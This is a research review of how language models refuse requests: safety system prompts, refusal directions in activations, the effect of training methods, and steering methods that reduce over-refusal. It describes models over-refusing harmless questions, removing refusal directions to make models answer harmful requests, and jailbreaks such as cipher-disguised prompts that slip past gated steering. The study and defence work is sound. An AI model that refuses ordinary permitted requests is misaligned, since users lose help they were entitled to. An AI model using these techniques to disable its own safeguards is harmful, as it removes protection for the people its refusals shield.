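In a rough check using Zheng and colleagues' counts of individual answers, adding the Llama 2 prompt to Vicuna had the same effect on behaviour that Gupta and Tanwisuth found when they changed the wording. Without a prompt, Vicuna refused harmful questions 97% of the time and harmless ones 0.25% of the time. With the prompt, it refused them 99.7% and 2.4% of the time. The model's ability to separate harmful from harmless questions (d′) is therefore about 4.7 in both conditions, while its bias against refusing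 (c) falls from 0.45 to −0.37.

For Mistral v0.1, the data don't show whether the prompt improved discrimination. The same calculation gives a rise in d′ from 3.4 to 4.6, but the unprompted model never refused in 2,000 answers to harmless questions, so its true refusal rate, and therefore its d′, is uncertain. If its d′ had already been 4.6, it would have refused about two harmless questions in a million, and 2,000 answers would almost certainly contain no refusals. Testing the model on harder harmless questions, ones it sometimes refuses without a prompt, would settle this.

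A larger problem is that Zheng and colleagues measured activations at the last input token. This is a template token, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues later found mainly the refusal signal. The harmfulness signal is clearest at the last token of the instruction, which Zheng and colleagues didn't plot, so a safety prompt could have improved the model's recognition of harmful requests there without their results showing it.

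The behavioural scores can't rule this out either, because d′ depends only on refusals. If a prompt improved recognition but the improvement didn't affect the decision to refuse, d′ would stay the same. Together, the studies support the narrower claim that handwritten prompts add little to the separation between harmful and harmless requests that affects that decision.

A direct test would run the same requests with and without a safety prompt and measure the harmfulness and refusal directions, each at its own token. Chua and colleagues measured at both tokens, but to study how jailbreaks change the user's message.

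Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, designed a test for the refusal direction alone, using messages in which people disclose suicidal thoughts, where a refusal can itself be harmful. For each message, they measured how far a response protocol written with clinicians moved the activations along the refusal direction. They then subtracted the average shift from the activations in runs without the protocol and added it back in runs with it. If refusals change accordingly, the shift is at least part of the cause. The same procedure would work for a safety prompt and for the harmfulness direction.

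Their behavioural results also show that a prompt can improve answers while reducing refusals. The clinicians' protocol lowered both the refusal rate and the number of responses with risky features, such as ignoring what the person had disclosed. Telling the model only that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made it engage more, but did not reliably make its responses safer. Suppressing the refusal direction had a similar result. The protocol must therefore have done more than make the models less likely to refuse.

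System prompts may also affect refusal through directions other than the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* used contrasting system messages to extract a direction for a compliant persona. Steering along this direction suppressed refusal, even though it was far from parallel to the refusal direction.

### What xAI reports about Grok

Developers can test system prompts on much larger models, such as xAI's Grok 4. According to the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model refused far more harmful requests when xAI put its refusal policy in the system prompt. The card says the refusals were also "more precise" because Grok 4 reasoned about the policy before answering and refused only requests with clear harmful intent.

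If that is right, the prompt improved discrimination, contrary to what Gupta and Tanwisuth found on average. It's plausible that a model that writes out its reasoning can apply a policy to the details of a request in a way the small models of 2023 could not, but the published figures don't test this. With its safeguards in place, the share of harmful requests Grok 4 answered rounds to 0.00. The card gives no rate without the prompt and no measure of over-refusal, so the change in d′ can't be calculated.

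xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) explains the arrangement for outside developers who build on the model. A fixed safety prompt comes before every conversation and lists 12 kinds of prohibited activity, including cyberattacks and making weapons. If a developer writes a system message, xAI's software adds it after the safety prompt, so the developer can add restrictions but can't delete the policy. This model also answered 0.00 of the harmful requests, both with reasoning and with reasoning switched off. Reasoning was therefore not necessary for the low rate, although it might still have made refusals more selective.

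xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) later disclosed that those zeros came only from English prompts, because of an error in the evaluation settings. Across six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests with reasoning on and 5% with it off. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, and the model had also changed.

The cards also show xAI relying more on training to teach its policy. Grok 4 reasoned about a policy in its prompt. For Grok 4.1, xAI trained the model on demonstrations of suitable answers to harmful and harmless requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes fine-tuning on examples in which the model reasons about the refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on both kinds of request.

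Making models follow system prompts more closely can make harmful prompts more effective as well as safety prompts. In an automated audit where the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4 cooperated 16% of the time, Grok 4.1 20% and Grok 4.20 32%. xAI attributes the increase to better instruction following. A different test in the same card, which used a fixed set of jailbreak templates in the system message, found a rate of 0.00, so the weakness depends on how the prompt encourages misuse.

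By August 2026, system prompts were used partly to prevent refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) attributes the model's basic refusal behaviour to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The system prompts steer the model toward honesty and away from over-refusing harmless or hypothetical discussions, and give special attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some products also have separate filters for the most severe harms. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93% of harmful requests across six languages, but xAI doesn't report how much the system prompt contributed to that result.

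## Do safety training and refusal steering act on the same part of the model?

The simplest account is that safety training builds or strengthens one refusal direction, and steering pushes along the same direction by hand. If so, a vector should work in much the same way however the developer trained the model. The rival account is that training creates a more complicated structure that a single vector only approximates. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the single-direction account contested. The evidence so far suggests that steering acts on part of what training changes, and that its effects depend on how the model was trained.

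### Before and after training

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 forum post, reported that base models, which have had no chat or safety training, refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. Chat training seemed to reinforce an existing refusal mechanism in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but the evidence from LLaMA 1 7B suggested otherwise. LLaMA 1 7B's training data predates ChatGPT, so it can't have learned refusals from chatbot transcripts, as later base models may have.

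In the same figures, chat training nearly doubled refusals of harmful requests without adding false refusals, which corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 1.8 to 3.2. A uniform push toward refusal would have increased false refusals too.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared directions in base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training hardly changed the direction that separates true statements from false ones, but it did change the refusal direction. Steering with the trained model's refusal direction worked in the base model, while the base model's direction had little effect in the trained one. Perhaps the base model's later layers can already turn activation along the trained direction into a refusal, but harmful prompts don't yet produce much of that activation. The base model's refusal direction would then mostly reflect the prompts' subject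 matter.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) followed one small model, OLMo 2 1B, through its published training stages. The base model rarely refused, and removing its difference vector had almost no effect. After supervised training, the vector controlled refusal, and it pointed in nearly the same direction through DPO and reinforcement learning. Removing it had a larger effect after those later stages, but the stages differ in both training method and data, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the increase.

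### What training changes in the weights

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, examined the weights directly. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every input combined a task with an object, because harm often lies in the combination. Designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or telling the history of bombs is not. They then applied supervised safety training, DPO or unlearning, which also lowers the probability of unwanted answers, and repeated parts of the analysis on Llama 2 and Llama 3. The quantity of interest was the change in an MLP's weights:

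ΔW = W(after safety training) − W(before)

The change was small and had almost no effect on safe inputs. The activations for unsafe inputs came to form a separate cluster, and a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance in that cluster, compared with 12% for the leading direction in the safe cluster.

A simplified case shows how this resembles steering and how it differs. Suppose ΔW responds to only one input pattern, p, and writes its output along only one direction, u. For an activation a, training then adds

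ΔW a = σ (p · a) u

where σ is a fixed strength. This is steering along u, except that the push depends on how closely the input matches p. If p · a is 5 for a harmful request and 0.1 for a harmless one, the harmful request gets a push 50 times as large. Ordinary steering would push both equally. Real updates involve several patterns, and the rest of the MLP reshapes the result before it reaches the residual stream, but the example shows why training can be selective when a fixed vector isn't.

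Jain and colleagues tested their account by exaggerating the weight change, using W(before) + αΔW with α above 1. After supervised training, this made models more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved their performance on safe inputs. They also found that successful jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, so ΔW barely acted on them. In the simplified case, such a prompt doesn't match p, but adding a vector along u would still change its activations because steering doesn't depend on the match. However, most of this evidence comes from the artificial language, where the jailbreaks were also artificial.

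### How many refusal directions are there?

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to suppress refusal, which leaves open whether other directions also control it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for them by optimisation instead of averaging. They searched for vectors with three properties: adding more of the vector makes refusal more likely, removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, and removing it barely affects answers to harmless ones. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, of the form

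r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. Such a region is a cone. Models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families all had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest vectors in a cone got worse as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that didn't affect each other when removed, and found several. Each new one controlled refusal less well than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together had a greater effect than removing the standard difference-in-means vector. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism,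 but weaker evidence about what safety training built, because a search that rewards control over refusal might find mechanisms that the model rarely uses. All the searches also used the same target answers, which the researchers had generated with the standard vector.

When used for steering on XSTest, the optimised vector also made models refuse more harmful requests than the standard difference-in-means vector did at any given rate of over-refusal. A poor trade-off from difference-in-means steering is therefore partly due to the choice of vector.

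In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories to test whether the direction depends on the reason for refusing. The categories included hate speech, help with crime, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or abilities.

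These directions had almost the same effect when the researchers steered with them. In Gemma, each one raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless prompts. The responses differed mainly in wording. With the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, the model stressed in its refusals that it wasn't human, while the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

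At such high refusal rates, differences in selectivity would be hard to see. The test set was also unusually hard, because the researchers chose prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones (a d′ of zero). Still, none of the directions improved much on that. Accuracy stayed below 54% in all three models, even where a direction raised refusals only slightly.

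Removing directions gave a different result from adding them. On a common pool of refused prompts, removing any one category's direction turned at most 14% of Gemma's refusals into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories turned 81%. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active across categories, and others belonged to one style or subject. Adding a large amount of any one direction would affect the shared features, whereas removing one direction leaves many of them in place. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly splits refusal into a common direction and a remainder for each type.

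### Why refusal occupies so few dimensions

The wording of the training data may explain part of this geometry. Safety datasets contain many refusals that begin the same way, often with "I". For the first token of a refusal, r, the training loss changes with the final activation h according to

gradient = (average output vector of the tokens the model expects) − w(r)

where w(r) is the output vector for that token. Training moves activations against the gradient, so it pulls them toward w(r). If every refusal starts with the same token, every example pulls toward the same vector.

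Labunets measured the resulting spread with the stable rank, which works as an effective number of dimensions. It equals 1 when all the changes lie along a single line. For the opening tokens themselves it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common opening token)

The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I", and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. When the model's activations on 60 harmful prompts were compared with its average activation on harmless ones, the differences had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Simulated training steps on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps on other answers moved them the opposite way.

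To test the effect of variety, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens, and compared the copies at the first point where they refused at least 60% of the time. More varied openings spread refusal over more dimensions and made it harder to remove with one vector. The result comes from one model with a billion parameters, and it concerns how refusals begin more than how they are worded throughout. But it suggests that a single dominant direction is partly a product of repetitive training data.

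### The same base models, trained in three ways

Nguyen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of training methods. They applied plain supervised training, reasoning-augmented training (in which the model reasons about safety before it answers) or ORPO to separate copies of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first two methods used the same 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 prompts matched from the collection that the safety prompts came from. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may therefore partly reflect the data.

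Each cell below lists, in order, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak (2,000 disguised harmful prompts), the attack success rate on StrongREJECT (the mix of 420 plain and disguised prompts), and over-refusal on XSTest.

| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.1% / 72.1% / 0.4% | 55.5% / 65.5% / 6.0% | 51.2% / 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 44.2% / 31.0% / 36.0% | 47.8% / 34.3% / 59.6% | 35.3% / 7.4% / 62.4% |
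| Reasoning-augmented | 38.6% / 7.9% / 0.8% | 45.3% / 6.7% / 42.8% | 36.6% / 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 3.4% / 0.0% / 31.6% | 21.8% / 1.2% / 34.4% | 18.8% / 3.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO stopped the most attacks, but it also made Gemma refuse nearly a third of the harmless prompts, while reasoning-augmented training made it refuse almost none. A rough calculation from the WildJailbreak and XSTest figures puts Gemma's d′, a measure of how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones, at 2.7 after reasoning-augmented training, 2.3 after ORPO and 0.5 after supervised training. The first two are about equally good at telling requests apart, but the ORPO version refuses far more readily, with a criterion of −0.67 compared with 1.06 (lower means readier to refuse).

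Nguyen and colleagues then extracted a refusal direction from every version. Each method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. In all three models, the supervised and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning-augmented one. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine similarity between the supervised and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the differences, because directions recomputed from resampled prompts usually had similarities above 0.9.

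How the direction's strength changed across layers also depended on the training method. In Llama and Qwen, it peaked in the middle-to-late layers after supervised training and ORPO, but rose gradually after reasoning-augmented training. One possible reason is that a model that reasons before answering doesn't have to decide to refuse by the end of the prompt, so the direction there may capture an earlier stage of the decision. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning-augmented Llama often refused plain harmful requests without writing any reasoning first, and its direction still differed from the others.

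### Why the same steering had different effects

Nguyen and colleagues steered at two sets of layers, which they call recognition layers and execution layers. The recognition layers had the strongest refusal direction relative to the size of the activations. The execution layers had the largest causal effect, which they measured by replacing a harmful prompt's activations at one layer with those from a harmless prompt and seeing how far the model moved from refusing to complying. The table shows the results as α rose from 0 to 20, on 250 WildJailbreak prompts and 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

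| Model and training | Attack success, strongest direction | MMLU, strongest direction | Attack success, largest causal effect | MMLU, largest causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, supervised | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning-augmented | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, supervised | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
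| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

Steering where the direction was strongest usually stopped more attacks. This makes sense because the causal test replaces a whole activation. Late in the model, that transfers a decision that earlier layers have mostly computed, so late layers score highly. Adding one vector there is a much smaller change, and few layers remain to turn it into a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that reasoning may amplify the vector's effect in Gemma's reasoning-augmented version.

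The comparison is not entirely fair, though. Activations grow as they pass through the layers, so the same α is a relatively stronger push at the earlier layers, where the direction was strongest. A stronger push would also explain why Qwen lost so much general knowledge when steered there. In Qwen's ORPO version, steering at the layers with the largest causal effect reduced attacks slightly more, with almost no loss of general knowledge. These are single runs, and the two unsteered MMLU scores for that version already differ by 7.5 points.

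Llama did much worse. Its other two versions collapsed as the supervised one had, with MMLU scores at α = 10 of 4% after reasoning-augmented training and zero after ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to overlap between safety and general ability in Llama. Its MLPs help to recall facts, and a steering vector added to the residual stream changes the input to every later MLP. They argue that in Gemma, information about safety and general ability lies in nearly perpendicular directions.

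Activation size may explain much of the difference between Llama and Gemma instead. Joad and colleagues steered the official chat version of Gemma-2-9B with α = 100 but used only 2.5 for Llama-3-8B, with vectors of length 1 in both cases. If activations in Nguyen and colleagues' versions differ in size by a similar amount, α = 10 was very strong steering for Llama and mild steering for Gemma. Random guessing on a four-option test gives about 25%, and Llama had scored only 28.5% to 35.5% before steering. Its score of zero afterwards means it had stopped giving usable answers, which suggests a breakdown in output more than a loss of knowledge. Comparing the models at strengths that produce the same rise in refusals would show whether safety and ability overlap more in Llama.

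Training also affected how much steering could achieve. Gemma's ORPO version already refused nearly all harmful requests, so steering it toward refusal lowered attack success only from 3.2% to 2.8%. Steering it away from refusal was more useful, reducing over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% while raising attack success from 3.2% to 4.0%. Steering Qwen's supervised version away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised attack success from 31.2% to 39.6%.

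Steering a single attention head didn't improve refusal in any version tested. In the supervised fine-tuned and ORPO versions of Gemma, many components had similar effects on refusal, so the others could compensate for a change in one. In Llama, one head had a clearly larger effect than the others, but the intervention disrupted the model's output even at zero steering strength (α = 0), which suggests a problem with the procedure.

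From these results, Nguyen and colleagues describe a "trilemma" among three goals: refusal should not depend on a few fragile components, steering toward safety should preserve general ability, and small local changes should be able to correct mistakes. None of their training methods achieved all three. This fairly describes the nine trained models, but Nguyen and colleagues don't show that the goals conflict in principle. Their case against ORPO also relies on its over-refusal, although the second goal concerns general ability under steering, which the ORPO version of Gemma kept.

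### How much do the two methods share?

Safety training and refusal steering overlap enough for a vector to remain useful across quite different kinds of training. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured how a jailbreak shifts a model's activations and then subtracted that shift. This restored many refusals, even for other types of jailbreak, in chat models trained with supervised learning, reinforcement learning or DPO. A direction can also outlast further training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change the layer at which researchers find the refusal direction. But when they wrote the original model's direction into a medical version of Llama 2 at the new layer, attack success on one set of hostile prompts fell from 18.4% to 10.8%.

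It is therefore reasonable to say that safety training and refusal steering act on the same subspace, but training also determines which requests activate refusal, which a fixed vector doesn't do. The training method changes the refusal direction, the layers where it is strongest and how much improvement is still possible, so a developer who retrains a model should extract the vector again and retune both the layer and α.

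## How can steering refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones?

Steering can refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones if the change it makes to the model's activations depends on the request. A gate or a learned map can leave the activations nearly unchanged for harmless requests and shift them towards refusal only for harmful ones. On small open models, this removes most of steering's side effects. It works only as well as the activations separate the two kinds of request, so a harmful prompt whose activations resemble those of a harmless one can avoid being steered.

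### What it costs to steer every input

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, on every prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Joad and colleagues used to split activations into features, instead of a difference-in-means vector. Their autoencoder had 24,576 features, with 32 active at a time.

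To find a refusal feature, they had the model refuse a request for a Molotov cocktail manual and listed the features, fewer than 100, that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then raised candidate features on 250 test prompts and kept the one that increased refusals most consistently. To steer the model, they held this feature at a fixed high value for every prompt. The refusal rates below are for WildGuard, a test set that includes disguised prompts.

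| Value of the refusal feature | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model also resisted more attacks spread over several turns. But its discriminability (d′), calculated from these figures, fell from 1.8 to 1.6 and then 1.3, so steering made the model both more likely to refuse and worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

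Steering also lowered scores on knowledge and mathematics tests, though O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it picked option C far more often than any other. To check whether the refusal feature was responsible, they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. Performance fell at least as much on some tests, and the model said that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing any feature to a high value, and choosing a better refusal feature might not prevent it. They recommended steering only when necessary, which would avoid both needless refusals and lower performance on harmless prompts.

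### A gate on the activations

Conditional activation steering (CAST) steers a model toward refusal only when it detects a harmful prompt. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) used two vectors for each layer, one to detect harmful prompts and one to cause refusal.

The condition vector, c, came from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories, each matched with a random everyday instruction. The researchers averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens and took the direction along which the two sets varied most. The refusal vector, v, came from ordinary instructions followed by typical openings of refusals or of helpful answers. While the model runs, CAST compares the activation h with its own projection onto c. The cosine similarity between these two is just the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so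 the rule is roughly

h′ = h + αv if |cos(h, c)| is past the threshold θ

h′ = h otherwise

In practice, the method also applies a tanh function to the projection. The layer determines whether a similarity above or below the threshold counts as harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open chat model, the software checked the similarity at layer 7 and steered when it fell below 0.048. An automatic search chose the layer, threshold and side that best balanced missed harmful requests against false alarms.

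Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new everyday instructions:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

These rates are comparable with those of safety-trained Llama models on the same prompts. The gate raised d′ from about 1.5 to 2.9 in Hermes 2 Pro and from 1.7 to 2.6 in OLMo, whereas the fixed push in Phi-3 Mini did not raise it. A small Qwen model steered with an ungated refusal vector refused to name two countries that use the euro. It answered when the gate was added, but wrongly gave the European Union as the first country.

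However, the harmless half of this test was easy. Everyday instructions rarely contain alarming words, and the condition vector came from a similar contrast between harmful prompts and everyday instructions, so it may partly detect topic and vocabulary. A harmless question that contains an alarming word, such as how to kill a computer process, would be a harder case. Adding more training prompts also soon stopped helping. The researchers attribute this to CAST's reliance on representations the model already has, which means its performance is limited by how well the model represents harm.

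The gate has a threshold that a deployer can raise or lower, and separate condition vectors can serve separate categories of harm.

### A map that sends harmless activations to zero

AlphaSteer has no on-off switch. It multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds the result:

h′ = h + λMPh

The first matrix, P, comes from a large collection of harmless activations. It keeps only the part of an activation that lies in their null space, the set of directions in which none of them has any component. For a harmless activation, Ph is therefore zero, and so is the push. The second matrix, M, is fitted by least squares so that MPh is as close as possible to the refusal vector, r, for each harmful prompt in a collection. λ sets the strength of the push.

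Suppose a model has two numbers per token, and all the harmless activations lie on the first axis. P then deletes the first number and keeps the second. If a typical harmful prompt is at (1, 2), P turns it into (0, 2). M has to turn that into r, so it multiplies r by half of the second number.

| Request | Activation | After P | What steering adds (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | Nothing |
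| Plainly harmful | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | r |
| Harmful but disguised | (3, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) | 0.1r |

The disguised request gets a tenth of the push because its activation looks almost harmless. Setting λ to 10 would give it the full vector, but the plainly harmful request would then get ten times the vector, which could wreck the output. Real harmless activations also stray a little from the axis, and one at (2, 0.2) would get the same push as the disguised request at any strength. CAST has the same problem in this example, because a threshold of 1 on the second number misses the disguised request and a threshold of 0.1 catches both it and the harmless one. No setting of λ or θ can separate two requests that have the same component in the direction the method uses.

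Chua and colleagues found such cases in Llama-3.1-8B, where jailbreaks that hid the request in a disguised format produced almost no harmfulness signal at the prompt. Consistent with this, *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaSteer on the same model stopped only 59% of attacks written in cipher, compared with 89% to 100% for six other types of attack. On Qwen2.5-7B it stopped 97% of the cipher attacks, so the weakness depends on the model as well as the disguise.

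The method also needs a wide sample of harmless requests, because a direction counts as unused if no training prompt uses it, even if other harmless requests do. Weng and colleagues compared the usual version, trained on 12,000 harmless prompts, with one trained on 2,000. With the smaller set, the share of safe XSTest questions that the model failed to answer properly rose from 12% to 40% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.3% to 29.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score also fell from 95% to 55%. They attribute this to the size of the matrices that AlphaSteer has to fit. That is consistent with the fact that 2,000 activations can span at most 2,000 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B.

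Their own method, FineSteer, describes the harmful requests instead. It finds the few directions, V, along which known harmful activations vary most around their mean, μ, and computes how much of a new activation lies in them:

s(h) = ‖Vᵀ(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

Steering turns on when s is high, so an unusual harmless request should score low and not be steered. This helps when the detector has little harmless data to learn from, but it also makes the detector more likely to miss an unfamiliar kind of attack, which may score low too. When FineSteer used 2,000 harmless prompts, Llama failed to properly answer about 10% of safe XSTest questions and Qwen 4.5%, close to the results with the full set.

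### Steering toward refusal or away from it

Adding refusals doesn't help a model that already refuses too much. Lee and colleagues showed that CAST can also remove refusals for chosen kinds of request by subtracting the refusal vector instead of adding it. In *SCANS*, Cao, Yang and Zhao add the refusal vector when a request looks harmful and subtract it when the request looks harmless. For example, their method should subtract the vector when a user asks how to kill the lights in a room, a request that Llama 2 7B refused.

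The refusal vector is the usual difference in means, from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions. SCANS applies it only in the middle layers, where the vector raises the probability of words such as "cannot" and "reject". The harder step is to decide which way to steer. If a model is about to refuse a harmless question, its final activation may already look like that of a harmful one. SCANS therefore appends an agreeing word such as "Sure" to the request and measures how the activation changes:

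t(q) = (activation at the end of the request) − (activation after adding "Sure")

After a harmless question, "Sure" leads toward a helpful answer, while after a harmful one it leads toward unsafe text, so the changes should differ. The method averages t over known harmful questions to get a reference direction, d, and then compares:

s(q) = cosine between t(q) and d, averaged over several layers

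h′ = h + αv if s(q) is at least T, and h − αv if it is below T

Cao and colleagues tested SCANS on XSTest and on OKTest, a set of 300 safe questions that contain harmful-sounding words. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase. The last column is calculated from their XSTest figures, with the usual correction for perfect scores.

| Model | Safe XSTest questions refused | OKTest questions refused | Unsafe XSTest questions refused | d′ on XSTest |
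|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% → 9.2% | 53.7% → 0.3% | 100% → 93.5% | 2.6 → 2.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4% → 7.2% | 20.3% → 0.3% | 99.5% → 97.5% | 2.8 → 3.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 19.0% → 3.0% | 88.0% → 87.0% | 2.0 → 2.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 19.3% → 3.3% | 98.0% → 93.5% | 3.0 → 2.8 |

Over-refusal fell by an average of 24.7 percentage points on XSTest and 26.3 on OKTest. The models' ability to distinguish safe from unsafe questions, measured by d′, clearly rose in Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 7B but barely changed in Llama 2 7B. On XSTest, the method therefore mostly made Llama 2 7B answer more often, which may be what a deployer wants for such an overcautious model. In Vicuna 13B, refusals of unsafe questions fell about as much as refusals of safe ones.

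Choosing the sign of the steering can also make a model refuse more harmful requests. With SCANS, Vicuna 7B's refusal rate rose from 76% to 98% on MaliciousInstruct, the set of harmful questions that Zheng and colleagues also used. But misjudging a harmful request is worse with SCANS than with CAST, because SCANS then pushes the model toward answering, while CAST leaves it to behave as it would have without steering. That probably explains why Llama 2 7B, which had refused every unsafe XSTest question, began to answer some of them with SCANS.

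### The methods side by side

Weng and colleagues tested several of these methods against the same seven types of jailbreak, including BiPO, which learns one strong vector and applies it to every request. The over-refusal column shows the share of safe XSTest questions that the model did not properly answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: over-refusal |
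|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.6% | 7.2% | 79.4% | 3.6% |
| BiPO (fixed vector) | 1.0% | 91.6% | 0.3% | 92.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 8.7% | 12.0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| FineSteer | 1.9% | 9.4% | 0.7% | 4.0% |

CAST's attack success rate was between those of AlphaSteer and no steering, at 16.9% on Llama and 32.7% on Qwen. A fixed vector blocked nearly all attacks but also most safe questions. The selective methods blocked almost as many attacks and raised over-refusal by only a few points.

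To measure the gate's effect, the researchers switched it off in the Qwen version of FineSteer. The method still stopped 97% of one type of attack, the same as with the gate on, but the model's GSM8K score fell to 34%, compared with 95% with the gate and 97% without any steering. The gate therefore preserved most of the model's math ability without weakening its defense against those attacks. However, FineSteer is the researchers' own method, and they tested it only on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

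Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, ran a comparison that measured something different. They too had a method of their own in it. They trained a small network, E, to give high values to activations from false refusals and harmful answers, and low values to activations from appropriate responses. Steering then moves each activation a short step downhill:

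h′ = h − η∇E(h)

Here ∇E is the direction in which E rises fastest and η is the step size, so both the direction and the size of the push depend on the activation. For Llama-3.1-8B they report:

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Refusals on safe XSTest questions | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10.7% | 42.7% | 14.8% | 31.8% |
| CAST | 10.9% | 29.7% | 8.8% | 30.6% |
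| AlphaSteer | 11.1% | 22.7% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| Energy steering | 9.4% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 31.6% |

OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. All three methods reduced over-refusal while barely changing the share of harmful requests answered, so they made models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Jiang and colleagues presumably set up CAST and AlphaSteer to steer away from refusal, since adding a refusal vector would not make a model refuse less. If so, these figures measure how well the detectors spare harmless requests, but not how much harm the refusal-adding versions would stop. The extra computation added at most about 0.2 seconds to an average of 1.6 seconds per prompt.

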